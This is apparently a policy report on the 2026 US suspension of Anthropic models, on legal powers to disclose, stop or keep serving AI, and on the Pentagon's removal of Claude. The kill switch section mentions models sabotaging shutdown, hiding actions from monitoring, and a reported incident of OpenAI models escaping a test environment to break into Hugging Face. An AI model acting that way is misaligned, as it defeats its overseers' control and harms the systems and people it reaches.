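The letter was what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. The Bureau can use such a letter to tell one company privately that a certain kind of export now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. Kessler said that the June letter had not gone through the review by other departments that licence applications receive, and that it did not have to.

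The bureau has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

That breadth is hard to reconcile with the rules the letter cited. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that one of them concerns military intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The letter did not explain how Fable 5 enabled such uses, and it is hard to see how the rule would apply to a French hospital. The letter's other citation was to a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Liccardo and his colleagues asked whether the department had followed that law's consultation process.

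The government might have had a firmer basis for the suspension if it had kept the Biden administration's January 2025 rule, which put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the export control list. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. As a result, the list had no obvious category for Fable 5 in June 2026.

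The main dispute is about what Anthropic exports when a foreigner uses its model. Of the three possibilities Rozenshtein considers, the weights fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question, so controlling them would affect the company's foreign employees and hardly anyone else.

The model's answers are another candidate. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify, but one about a hospital's staff rota would not. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the letter named the models and didn't mention particular answers.

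The broadest possibility is that any use of the running model counts. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use software on American servers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered it.

To apply export controls to foreigners inside the United States, the government relies on the concept of a "deemed export", which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. But in a 2016 rule, the bureau said that potential access alone is not a release, because it does not reveal how the technology works. A person who uses Fable 5 sees its answers but learns nothing directly about its weights or code.

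The government could reply that a model's answers do reveal the model when collected in bulk. In distillation, a rival laboratory sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing the answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can laboriously work back from object code to the source code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from the deemed export rule. This comparison seems persuasive for ordinary customers but less so for a laboratory sending millions of questions. Even so, the government could have aimed an order against distillation at such laboratories and left hospitals alone.

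Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The later Harvard Law Review essay calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain" and also doubts most of the alternatives. It deserves more weight because it was written with the letter's text available.

No judge has ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June and asked a court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform, according to a summary of the complaint in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the suit once access returned, according to its lawyers at Spencer Fane. Anthropic could have tested the law by continuing to serve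 foreigners, but it would have risked prosecution. The order therefore had its full effect even though it might have failed in court.

### Who lost access, and what stopped?

In the best-reported government case, parts of the US National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, according to two unnamed people quoted in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). One of them said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. An editor at The Economist, citing an American official, wrote that the agency's red teams, which attack its own systems to find weaknesses, had lost the model because they were using it under Project Glasswing. Their testing may have slowed, though neither account gives the extent.

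In Europe, the clearest case is ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June, but the two sides were still discussing terms, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. On the Friday of the order, ENISA learned that it would not get the model, but none of its running services depended on it yet.

Two American companies, Cisco, which sells network equipment, and Dragos, which sells industrial security, told Bloomberg they could still use Mythos Preview, the older model from April. Anthropic had given this version to between 150 and 200 organisations, depending on the report, and it was not clear how the company decided which of them kept access.

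The wider claims are harder to confirm. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that British hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports his claim but doesn't name a hospital or describe what it could no longer do. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that many allied governments were already relying on Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, but it doesn't name any either. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses with the models built into their work stopped in the middle of tasks. That is likely for software companies, which adopt new models quickly.

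The suspension is unlikely to have caused a serious infrastructure failure, because it came so soon after Fable 5's release. Anthropic described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but none of them had used it for more than three days. A hospital or power company could hardly have tested it, approved it and come to depend on it in that time. Many staff were probably trying it out, but they could go back to whatever they had used the week before. If the grid company's alarm assistant had been running on Fable 5 that Friday night, the integrator could have switched it to Opus 4.8, because the order didn't cover Anthropic's other models. An order covering all Claude models would have been a much harder test for infrastructure operators.

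Cyber defence is an exception, because harm there would leave little trace. If a security team missed a flaw on 15 June that it would have found with Mythos 5, nobody has a record of it. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that more than 80 security leaders, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. They thought the loss mattered, although their letter does not measure it.

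### One company's obedience was enough

To suspend the models, the Commerce Department only had to write to Anthropic, a company under its jurisdiction that controlled every copy customers could reach. The department did not need to access any servers or give orders to customers abroad. Anthropic disagreed with the order but carried it out within hours, without the notice it gives customers before retiring a model.

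Anthropic also could not narrow the order. Lutnick's first letter applied the restriction by each person's nationality, which Anthropic could not see. His second applied it by organisation and exempted the organisations' foreign employees, so Anthropic only had to match a list of names against its customer accounts, which a model supplier can do quickly. The worldwide shutdown therefore resulted partly from how the department worded its first letter, and a differently worded order could have cut off foreign companies while American ones kept their access.

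Washington did not consult allied governments or give them notice, as Christakis observes. Britain reportedly asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" (The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the original Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and it had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before release. This access let Britain observe the models better than any other dependent state could, but gave it no way to keep them running.

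The United States does not accept such an arrangement for itself. On 5 June, a week before the letter, a presidential memorandum required American security agencies to prevent companies from disabling or altering AI systems the agencies depend on. According to the Just Security essay on the recall, Washington then made Anthropic do to allied governments what the memorandum prohibits suppliers from doing to the United States. An ally could not have protected itself by putting the same clause in its own contract with Anthropic, because the US order would have overridden it.

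### Was it a kill switch?

European politicians reacted within hours. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, said the suspension order disproved the claim that Washington would never cut off Europe's digital services. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, thinks this misreads the event. He argues that the US government wanted the models withdrawn for safety reasons and used the only legal tool available.

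His evidence is that the administration reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, Americans included. He finds no law that would have let the administration order this directly and immediately. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is better suited to making a company supply something than to making it stop, and no agency can recall software the way regulators recall drugs. Export control was available immediately, but it works by distinguishing foreigners from Americans. For the same reason, the United States restricted the export of strong encryption in the 1990s while Americans could use it freely at home. On this view, the reference to foreign nationals resulted from the use of export control and was not aimed at Europe.

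Lutnick's second letter partly supports Christakis, because it exempted the foreign employees of a hundred American organisations, which a government that objected to foreigners as such would hardly have done. Christakis also argues that Americans did not keep access while Europe was cut off, but for Mythos 5 that stopped being true on 26 June, when approved American organisations could use it and European ones could not. According to Techzine, Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations even after the government lifted its controls. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA received the model only in September, and even then it did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

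This does not prove that Washington meant to harm Europe. Semafor reports that American officials worried about partners with close links to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. Officials with that worry might approve domestic organisations before allies, but the allies would still have to manage without the model in the meantime.

People who were cut off tended to consider the motive irrelevant. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that Europeans had always known about their dependence but had never before been on "the side that actually has to face the kill switch". Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that, whatever the motive, a government can withdraw a hosted frontier model by administrative order at any time, without notice, and that the customer usually has no remedy under its contract. Christakis accepts that one government's decision was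 enough to remove the models and that the dependence is real.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether "kill switch" means the ability to stop a model that other countries use or a deliberate attack on Europe. The United States has that ability and used it, but the evidence from 12 June suggests that it was not deliberately attacking Europe.

The motive does help predict how long a shutdown will last. When Americans lose a model too, they press their own government to bring it back. Legion sued and American companies signed the open letter, and Fable 5 was back in under three weeks. Once American organisations had Mythos 5 again, domestic pressure to restore it to anyone else fell, and ENISA waited until September. Mythos 5 also has weaker safeguards, which probably explains part of the delay. Still, an order that spares the producer state's own users is a greater risk to a dependent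 state than one that cuts them off too.

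## What can governments legally order developers to do?

Governments have fairly strong legal powers to make a developer disclose information or withdraw a model. Their powers to make a developer keep serving a model are much weaker, and the best-known of these belongs to the United States, so a dependent state can't use it. Hardly any law covers demands to keep a version unchanged or hand over a working copy. Better laws would only partly help, because a state's own officials can enforce a ban but can't run a foreign developer's model.

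### Orders to disclose

The European Union has the broadest power of this kind. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models against any company that offers such a model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies. Under Article 91, it can demand documents from the developer. If these don't settle whether the developer is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92 and require access through the developer's API or to the source code. A developer that refuses or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

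The Commission sets a deadline in each request, so answers will probably take weeks. It has had these powers for only a few months and has little experience using them. The documents could show how a developer assessed its model's dangers, but a hospital couldn't use them to find out which filter changed last night.

The United States once had a compulsory scheme too. In January 2024 the Biden White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing industry towards national defence, to make developers of the most powerful systems report safety test results to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the underlying executive order a year later. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily agreed to show the authorities new tools before release.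 Six members of Congress have proposed compulsory independent security audits.

Britain may soon have a similar power. On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the aim is to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, and later regulations will supply the details. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment more broadly, as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and penalise those that refuse. On her reading, a developer might be covered merely because a British energy company used its model. Both accounts could be right if the government has drafted the clause more broadly than its aim requires.

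Smith opposes the clause partly because Britain depends on foreign models and could get them later if it asks too much of developers. She cites research finding that 7% of model releases reached Britain later than the United States or not at all, compared with 11% for the EU. She blames regulation, though developers may have other reasons to release models in their home market first.

### Orders to stop

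Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, though it may first try to agree on a solution with the developer. National authorities have a separate power over particular AI systems. *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a guide for businesses by the law firm NEPIC, cites Article 79(5), which lets these authorities take a risky system off their own market if the company responsible has not fixed it in time. The company normally gets no more than 15 working days to do so. NEPIC says it is unclear how this would work if the system ran outside the EU but caused harm inside it.

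A dependent state has already used a different law, on data protection, to make a developer suspend a service. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, with immediate effect. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes to satisfy the authority. The American export-control letter of June 2026 worked just as quickly.

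Rozenshtein notes that Amodei had called for a proper legal framework for blocking dangerous models only days before that letter. Two members of Congress have since proposed a law for such cases.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill on 23 July 2026 to give the government a clearer power than the export law it used in June. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the government had to "awkwardly use" that law.

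The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut a model down. It covers an AI system if its development used more than $100 million worth of computing power and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The lawyer Monique Bhargava told TechTarget that she reads this as covering frontier developers and the first companies to build systems on their models, but not everyday users. On her reading, a hospital would not have to build its own switch.

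The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such an incident might be unintended conduct by the model that killed at least ten people or did at least $100 million of damage. It might also be a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring or pursuing an unintended goal. The developer would have to obey "as soon as practicable", preserve the weights and notify users where it could. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* says the developer would carry out the order itself and officials would get no direct access to its servers. Defying the order could cost the developer up to $20 million a day.

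A developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. The model would stay off in the meantime. The developer could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill gives no such rights to a hospital that has lost access to the model, and it doesn't say when an order must end.

The sponsors present the bill as an answer to the June suspension and to a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill might not have applied to either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the July breach began during a test of an unreleased model, but the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and covers systems offered to others. In June, nobody had reported deaths,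 large losses or a model out of control. Even if the bill had passed, a government facing the June situation again might well return to export law.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants the House to vote before this Congress ends on 3 January. If it doesn't, he will be better placed to try again, because he joins the leadership of a Democratic House in January.

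### Britain's proposed switch

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a British shutdown power as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Under the text in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, ministers could order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems used in them, in an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises. Ministers would give operators as much notice as possible so that they could challenge an order in the High Court. Eleven MPs supported the plan, but the government did not.

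The power would apply mainly to machines in Britain. If a London hospital used a model that ran in Virginia, ministers would have no data centre in Britain to shut down. If the model ran near London, closing the whole data centre might also cut the hospital off from its patient records.

UK ministers have been hesitant about such powers. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that threatened national security. A week later they rejected a similar emergency power that Lord Clement-Jones had proposed in the House of Lords. A government spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model in the UK wouldn't stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*, 2026).

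That is a good answer to fears of an attack from abroad, but not to the worry that a British water company is using a faulty model, because the government would only need to stop the water company from using it. It may not need a special AI power to do this. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026) records that Part 4 of the bill would let ministers issue directions on national security grounds. These directions might be enough to make an operator disconnect a model.

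### Orders to keep serving

The Defense Production Act is also the main American law for making a company supply something. It lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other work. A person who wilfully disobeys can go to prison for up to a year. Congress must periodically renew most of the Act.

Hegseth raised using the Act against Anthropic in February 2026 but chose the supply chain designation instead, so no court decided whether the Act could compel the company to supply Claude on his terms.

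The government would have had a difficult case to make. The Commerce Department's rules under the Act let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, or if it doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were regular terms, and that a Claude trained to refuse less was a product it had never sold. The government could have replied that it wanted the same model under a different contract. The rules normally give a supplier ten or fifteen working days to accept or reject an order, with much shorter limits in emergencies.

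A dependent state could pass a similar law and apply it to the developer's local subsidiary. But a subsidiary that only sells subscriptions can't run the model, however heavily the state fines it.

Australia has gone further than most countries by allowing the government to intervene directly in operators' computer systems. Under Part 3A of its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, the responsible minister can authorise officials to demand information from an operator during a serious incident or direct it to act. If the operator is unable or unwilling to deal with a cyber incident, the government can send in the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber intelligence agency, to access the operator's computers, restore data and install software. The prime minister and defence minister must agree first, and each authorisation lasts for up to 20 days.

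These powers could get a hospital's own servers working again within days. They would do little to restore access to a hosted model, because the Act doesn't cover assets outside Australia and the agency would have no weights to install. Parliament designed the scheme for infrastructure operators and their service providers, so it is at best an indirect way to reach a foreign AI developer.

### Orders to freeze a version or hand over a copy

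The Commission could use Article 93 to keep a dangerous new version of a model off the European market, but the AI Act doesn't require the developer to keep offering the old one. If the developer has already retired the old version, banning the new one would leave a hospital that relies on the model with neither. The same would happen if a regulator forbade the hospital to use the new version because it was untested.

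The American kill switch bill comes slightly closer to giving the government the power to restore a model. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider requiring developers to be able to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version, but could decide against it.

Getting a working copy of a model by law is even harder. The Commission can ask for access to a model to evaluate it, but not to run it for hospitals. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets ministers requisition property under temporary emergency regulations, possibly including a server in Britain that holds a model's weights. The weights might be encrypted, though, and officials would get no copy if the developer kept them all in California.

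### Is it really easier to make a developer stop?

A state can usually enforce an order to stop a hosted model more easily than an order to keep it running. The developer can stop it in one step, and an official can check the result by sending the model a question. If the developer refuses, the state can order local operators to disconnect. Keeping the model running takes daily work and regular repairs by the developer's engineers, on computers the developer owns or rents. A state that depends on a foreign developer can't force those engineers to work or seize those computers, because they are in another country.

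Courts have faced this difficulty in ordinary business disputes. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores*, a supermarket company had promised in its lease to keep a shop open in a Sheffield shopping centre, but closed it because it was losing money. In 1997 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to order the company to reopen it. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that judges might have to keep deciding whether the company was running the shop properly. The landlord could claim damages instead.

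A developer ordered to keep providing a model could similarly run it on so few chips that it was too slow to use. Even if a parliament gave a regulator more power than a landlord has under a lease, the regulator would still have to decide whether the slow service was disobedience or a real shortage of chips.

A producer state has a better chance of enforcing its orders, because its jurisdiction lets it threaten the developer's managers with prosecution and often inspect the data centre. The United States could probably make an American developer keep a model running for a while, though it would have more trouble making reluctant researchers produce a good new one.

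The rule is reversed for an open-weight model running on the user's own machines, because nobody can recall the copies. The comparison therefore depends much more on who has the weights and can run them than on how a law describes the order.

### A hospital under two orders

Suppose a hospital in Lyon uses a hosted American model to summarise patient records and identify patients who may be ready to go home. The US government orders the developer to stop serving foreign customers, and the next morning a European regulator orders it to keep the hospital's service running. The AI Act gives regulators no such power, so this example assumes a new emergency law.

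| Who faces the penalty | What Washington could do | What the European regulator could do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Prosecute the company and its managers | Fine it, collect from its European assets, or bar it from the market |
| A European company that hosts the model | Restrict its access to American chips and software | Fine it or order it to keep its machines running |
| The hospital | Restrict its access to American technology | Penalise it for having no fallback |

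The developer will almost certainly obey the US government, because a wilful breach of American export controls can lead to 20 years in prison and the people at risk mostly live in the United States. The European fine could be large, but the developer can contest it for years. The regulator's most severe threat is a ban from the European market, but that would also make the hospital's loss permanent.

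The EU has tried to protect European companies from this kind of conflict since 1996, when a regulation known as the blocking statute forbade them to comply with certain American sanctions, now mostly those on Cuba and Iran. Telekom Deutschland still ended its telephone and internet contracts with the Hamburg branch of an Iranian bank, Bank Melli, after Washington restored sanctions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a national court could annul such a termination, but only after weighing the losses the company might suffer. Those could be large for Telekom, whose parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States. The statute doesn't list export controls on AI models, so it wouldn't help the hospital in Lyon. An American developer's European sales office also couldn't keep a hosted model running, whereas Telekom had its network in Germany and could physically have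 kept the bank connected.

The hospital's summaries stop on Friday evening. Doctors have to read the full records themselves, so discharges take longer, and by Monday patients may be waiting for beds. The regulator's order does not prevent any of this. If the developer eventually pays a fine, the money will probably go to a public budget, not to the hospital.

The hospital probably can't claim damages either. Anthropic's standard terms, as quoted by NEPIC, let the company suspend a service that the law prohibits and exclude liability for "any damage, liabilities, losses" that follow. NEPIC also warns British operators that the June suspension made a sudden cutoff a foreseeable risk, so regulators may penalise those whose resilience plans ignore it. A French regulator could take the same view, and the hospital might then be the first of the three to pay a fine, although neither government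 addressed its order to the hospital.

The European order could still help somewhat in bargaining, because the developer could show it to officials in Washington when asking for an exemption for hospitals. But Britain reportedly failed to get an exemption in June, so such a request might not work, at least in the first few days.

### Would a compulsory switch endanger infrastructure?

Some critics of the American bill argue that a compulsory off switch would itself be dangerous, as in the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*. If thousands of hospitals and power companies use one model, anyone who controls its off switch can interrupt them all, whether that is an official who misjudges an incident or a thief with a stolen password. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank,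 says officials are very unlikely to be able to use the bill to solve a cyber intrusion immediately, and that misuse is much more likely. He also expects companies to do the legal minimum and stop competing on safety.

Most of this danger already exists for hosted models. In June, Washington ordered a withdrawal with fewer conditions than the bill contains. The bill would let one more official order a shutdown, which adds another chance of a mistake. It might also make developers test their switches more thoroughly, which would probably reduce accidents.

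The objection is much stronger for isolated deployments, such as the Pentagon's copies of Claude. The bill covers companies that offer a model through an API, a hosted service or something similar, but it doesn't say whether they would also need an off switch in copies installed elsewhere. If Homeland Security's rules required one, developers might have to add remote connections, which attackers could try to use, to systems that are safer partly because they have none. The requirement would also be hard to reconcile with the June 2026 presidential memorandum, which told American security agencies to prevent suppliers from disabling the AI they depend on. When deciding which systems to cover, the Secretary would have to consider how developers make their weights available, so the department could exempt isolated copies.

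The sponsors' main reply is that the response would be gradual, since the government could order a developer to slow a model down before ordering it to shut the model off. Mark Beall, whose organisation, the AI Policy Network, supports the bill, said in the sponsors' announcement that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". In his view, customers will trust AI with more important work if its developer can stop it. This is plausible, but a hospital that relies on a model would not control when it is stopped, and the announcement does not address theft or misuse of the switch.

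The bill itself goes a little further and would require the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the risk that a shutdown or other measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. But an emergency order would only have to be proportionate to the incident, with no separate duty to check what else would stop working. Congress could require officials to find out, when there is time, which hospitals and power companies use the model and whether they can manage without it. Officials would then need a list of those operators before the emergency, and governments still have trouble finding out where operators use AI at all.

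## How long does it take to replace a model, and what does it cost?

The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude from its systems, and it could take that long only because its copies of the model kept working. Other operators of critical infrastructure would probably also need months to replace a model, unless they had already tested a second one. Installing the new model takes little of that time. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on secure military networks, as saying it is "simple to swap out the models". Most of the time goes into finding everything that depends on the old model, then adapting it, testing it and getting it approved again.

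### Where the time goes

The table divides the work into six parts and compares an ordinary office with the hypothetical grid company's control room. The comparisons are rough judgements, because hardly anyone has measured these costs separately.

| Work | In an office | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| Finding every use | Check accounts and ask staff | Larger, because contractors' products count too and someone may have to certify the result |
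| Rewriting instructions and tool connections | Hours or days for each use | About the same for each use |
| Testing and approval | Staff try the new model for a few days | Much larger, because the company needs evidence about rare errors and perhaps a regulator's consent |
| Moving data | Copy documents and chat histories | Similar in amount, but slower if the data can't leave a secure network |
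| Retraining staff | People learn as they go | Larger, because staff on duty have to know which answers to distrust |
| Renegotiating contracts | Take out a new subscription | Larger, because the integrator's and subcontractors' agreements may need changing too |

Rewriting the instructions for a new model is not always trivial, because small differences between models can break the software that depends on them. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same programming problems to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of answers that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the later version had started to put formatting marks around its code. A programmer can fix that quickly after noticing it. Both models are old and came from one developer, but a switch between developers could easily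 cause similar problems.

Testing and approval differ most between the two settings. Joe Saunders, who runs the defence contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system on military networks could take 12 to 18 months (Military Times, *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude*, 2026). Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office on those networks takes months.

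Kahn also studies automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on machines. She worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones. The heaviest users are most at risk, because they know best how the old model behaves and have built the most on it. An experienced control-room engineer would face the same risk.

The price of the old model is a poor guide to any of these costs. The US health department gave Claude to all its staff in December 2025, under a deal that charged each agency $1 for a year. When President Trump ordered agencies in February to stop using it, the department's deputy chief AI officer told staff that the department was disabling Claude and would keep their chat histories, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. The department could do this at once, presumably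 because little of its work yet depended on a tool that all staff had had for less than three months. But this only switched Claude off, and replacing it was a separate job.

### Seven months to remove Claude

The Pentagon's removal of Claude, which followed the dispute over its terms of use, is the best-documented replacement of a frontier model so far. The deadline moved twice. On 27 February Hegseth announced a six-month deadline, which fell on 27 August. On 6 March Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days, or until 2 September. On 2 April she issued an almost identical memo that restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). A legal alert on Mondaq gives 30 September as the date for ending all activity involving Anthropic.

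Alper (2026) reports in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* that Davies told officials to start with the systems behind the most critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. Units could ask to keep Claude for longer, but only for activities that directly supported national security and had no viable alternative, and they had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* adds that only Davies could grant an exemption. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected a flurry of requests. It is unclear how many Davies received or approved.

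Her order moved slowly down the hierarchy. The Air Force issued its own version on 21 May. Its research laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July, telling them to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove the products entirely by 1 September. When it sent that letter, 98 of the 180 days had passed. Some contractors had apparently heard earlier, but one that hadn't would have had 23 days to search its own systems and its suppliers'.

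Contractors could not always tell whether they were using Claude, because software companies build on each other's products and a program may send text to Anthropic without its buyer knowing. Turner told Reuters that contractors might also struggle to show that their software contained no open-source code originally written by Anthropic. A hospital asked to certify that it had removed a model would face the same difficulty with the AI features that vendors add to approved software.

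Lawyers writing on Mondaq think the legal duty to remove Claude was narrower than many contractors may have supposed. A contractor had to remove it only after a contracting officer told it to in writing, and only from work on the contract in question. It could keep Claude in its accounts department, for example, if it could document the separation. Before bidding for work that the ban covered, it had to make a "reasonable inquiry" into its own use. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* also advises contractors to look for indirect uses and to check carefully what a customer is asking them to certify.

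Capital Brief reported within days of the ban that some defence start-ups were already replacing Claude without waiting for instructions. One of their investors explained that firms with large military contracts read the requirements very strictly. Replacing a tool that the law might have let them keep was an extra cost, but a small one compared with losing a contract.

Palantir had a harder job replacing Anthropic's model in its Maven Smart System, which gives armed forces intelligence analysis and helps them select targets. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reported that Maven used many prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) built with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. One source said Palantir would have to choose another model and rebuild parts of its software. In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief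 digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran to a different model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

Military Times reports that some Pentagon staff delayed replacing Claude because they were still using it to build workflows, and that the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly in the hope of a settlement. Contractors had to decide whether to commit fully to another developer or keep a way back to Anthropic. This uncertainty has lasted well beyond the deadline because Anthropic has asked for a rehearing of the case it lost. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

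So the seven months included slow paperwork and deliberate delay as well as technical work. People could tolerate the delays because they still had a working model. A real cut-off would have forced everyone to hurry, and some would probably have started using the new model before testing it properly.

### What was finished by the deadline?

The Pentagon had moved most of its classified work off Anthropic's models by late September, but outsiders can't confirm that it had moved all of it. On 10 September Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% had moved, that Maven had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He didn't say what the 90% was a percentage of. On 5 October the department said that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, a statement it also gave to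 MeriTalk (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

That statement was a reply to the BBC, whose sources gave a different account. Several people familiar with the matter said that the department had still been using Claude the week before, in intelligence work and in operations against Iran, according to the BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Sources also described Claude as embedded in Maven, though it isn't clear whether they meant that it was still there in September.

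The two accounts are partly compatible if the last uses were outside Maven, in the remaining 10%. Michael had reason to make the change sound easy, and the BBC's sources included contractors who may have preferred Claude. In both accounts, some use continued until close to the deadline. Kahn concluded that such models are "not just plug and play".

Some use may have continued after October. Michael said on television on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", for its supply chain or for the things Anthropic refused to do, according to *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), an account of the interview on the partisan website Freedom Bunker. As quoted there, he did not rule out ordinary office work.

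Even so, the Pentagon was much faster than Saunders had predicted, partly, perhaps, because several replacements were already on their way to approval. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* reported in February that xAI had just agreed to supply its model Grok for classified systems, and that OpenAI's and Google's models were available on unclassified ones. The Pentagon could also speed up its own approvals, whereas a power company has to wait for its regulator.

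### Did the work suffer?

In March, one official said that staff were doing some searches of large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Programmers had lost Claude Code, and developers were about to lose the agents they had made for sifting data. A contractor complained that Grok often gave different answers to the same question.

By September, Michael was saying that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. He was defending his own policy and comparing new models with one that had not changed during a year of rapid progress. But the claim is plausible, because a replacement that arrives seven months later will often be better than the model it replaces.

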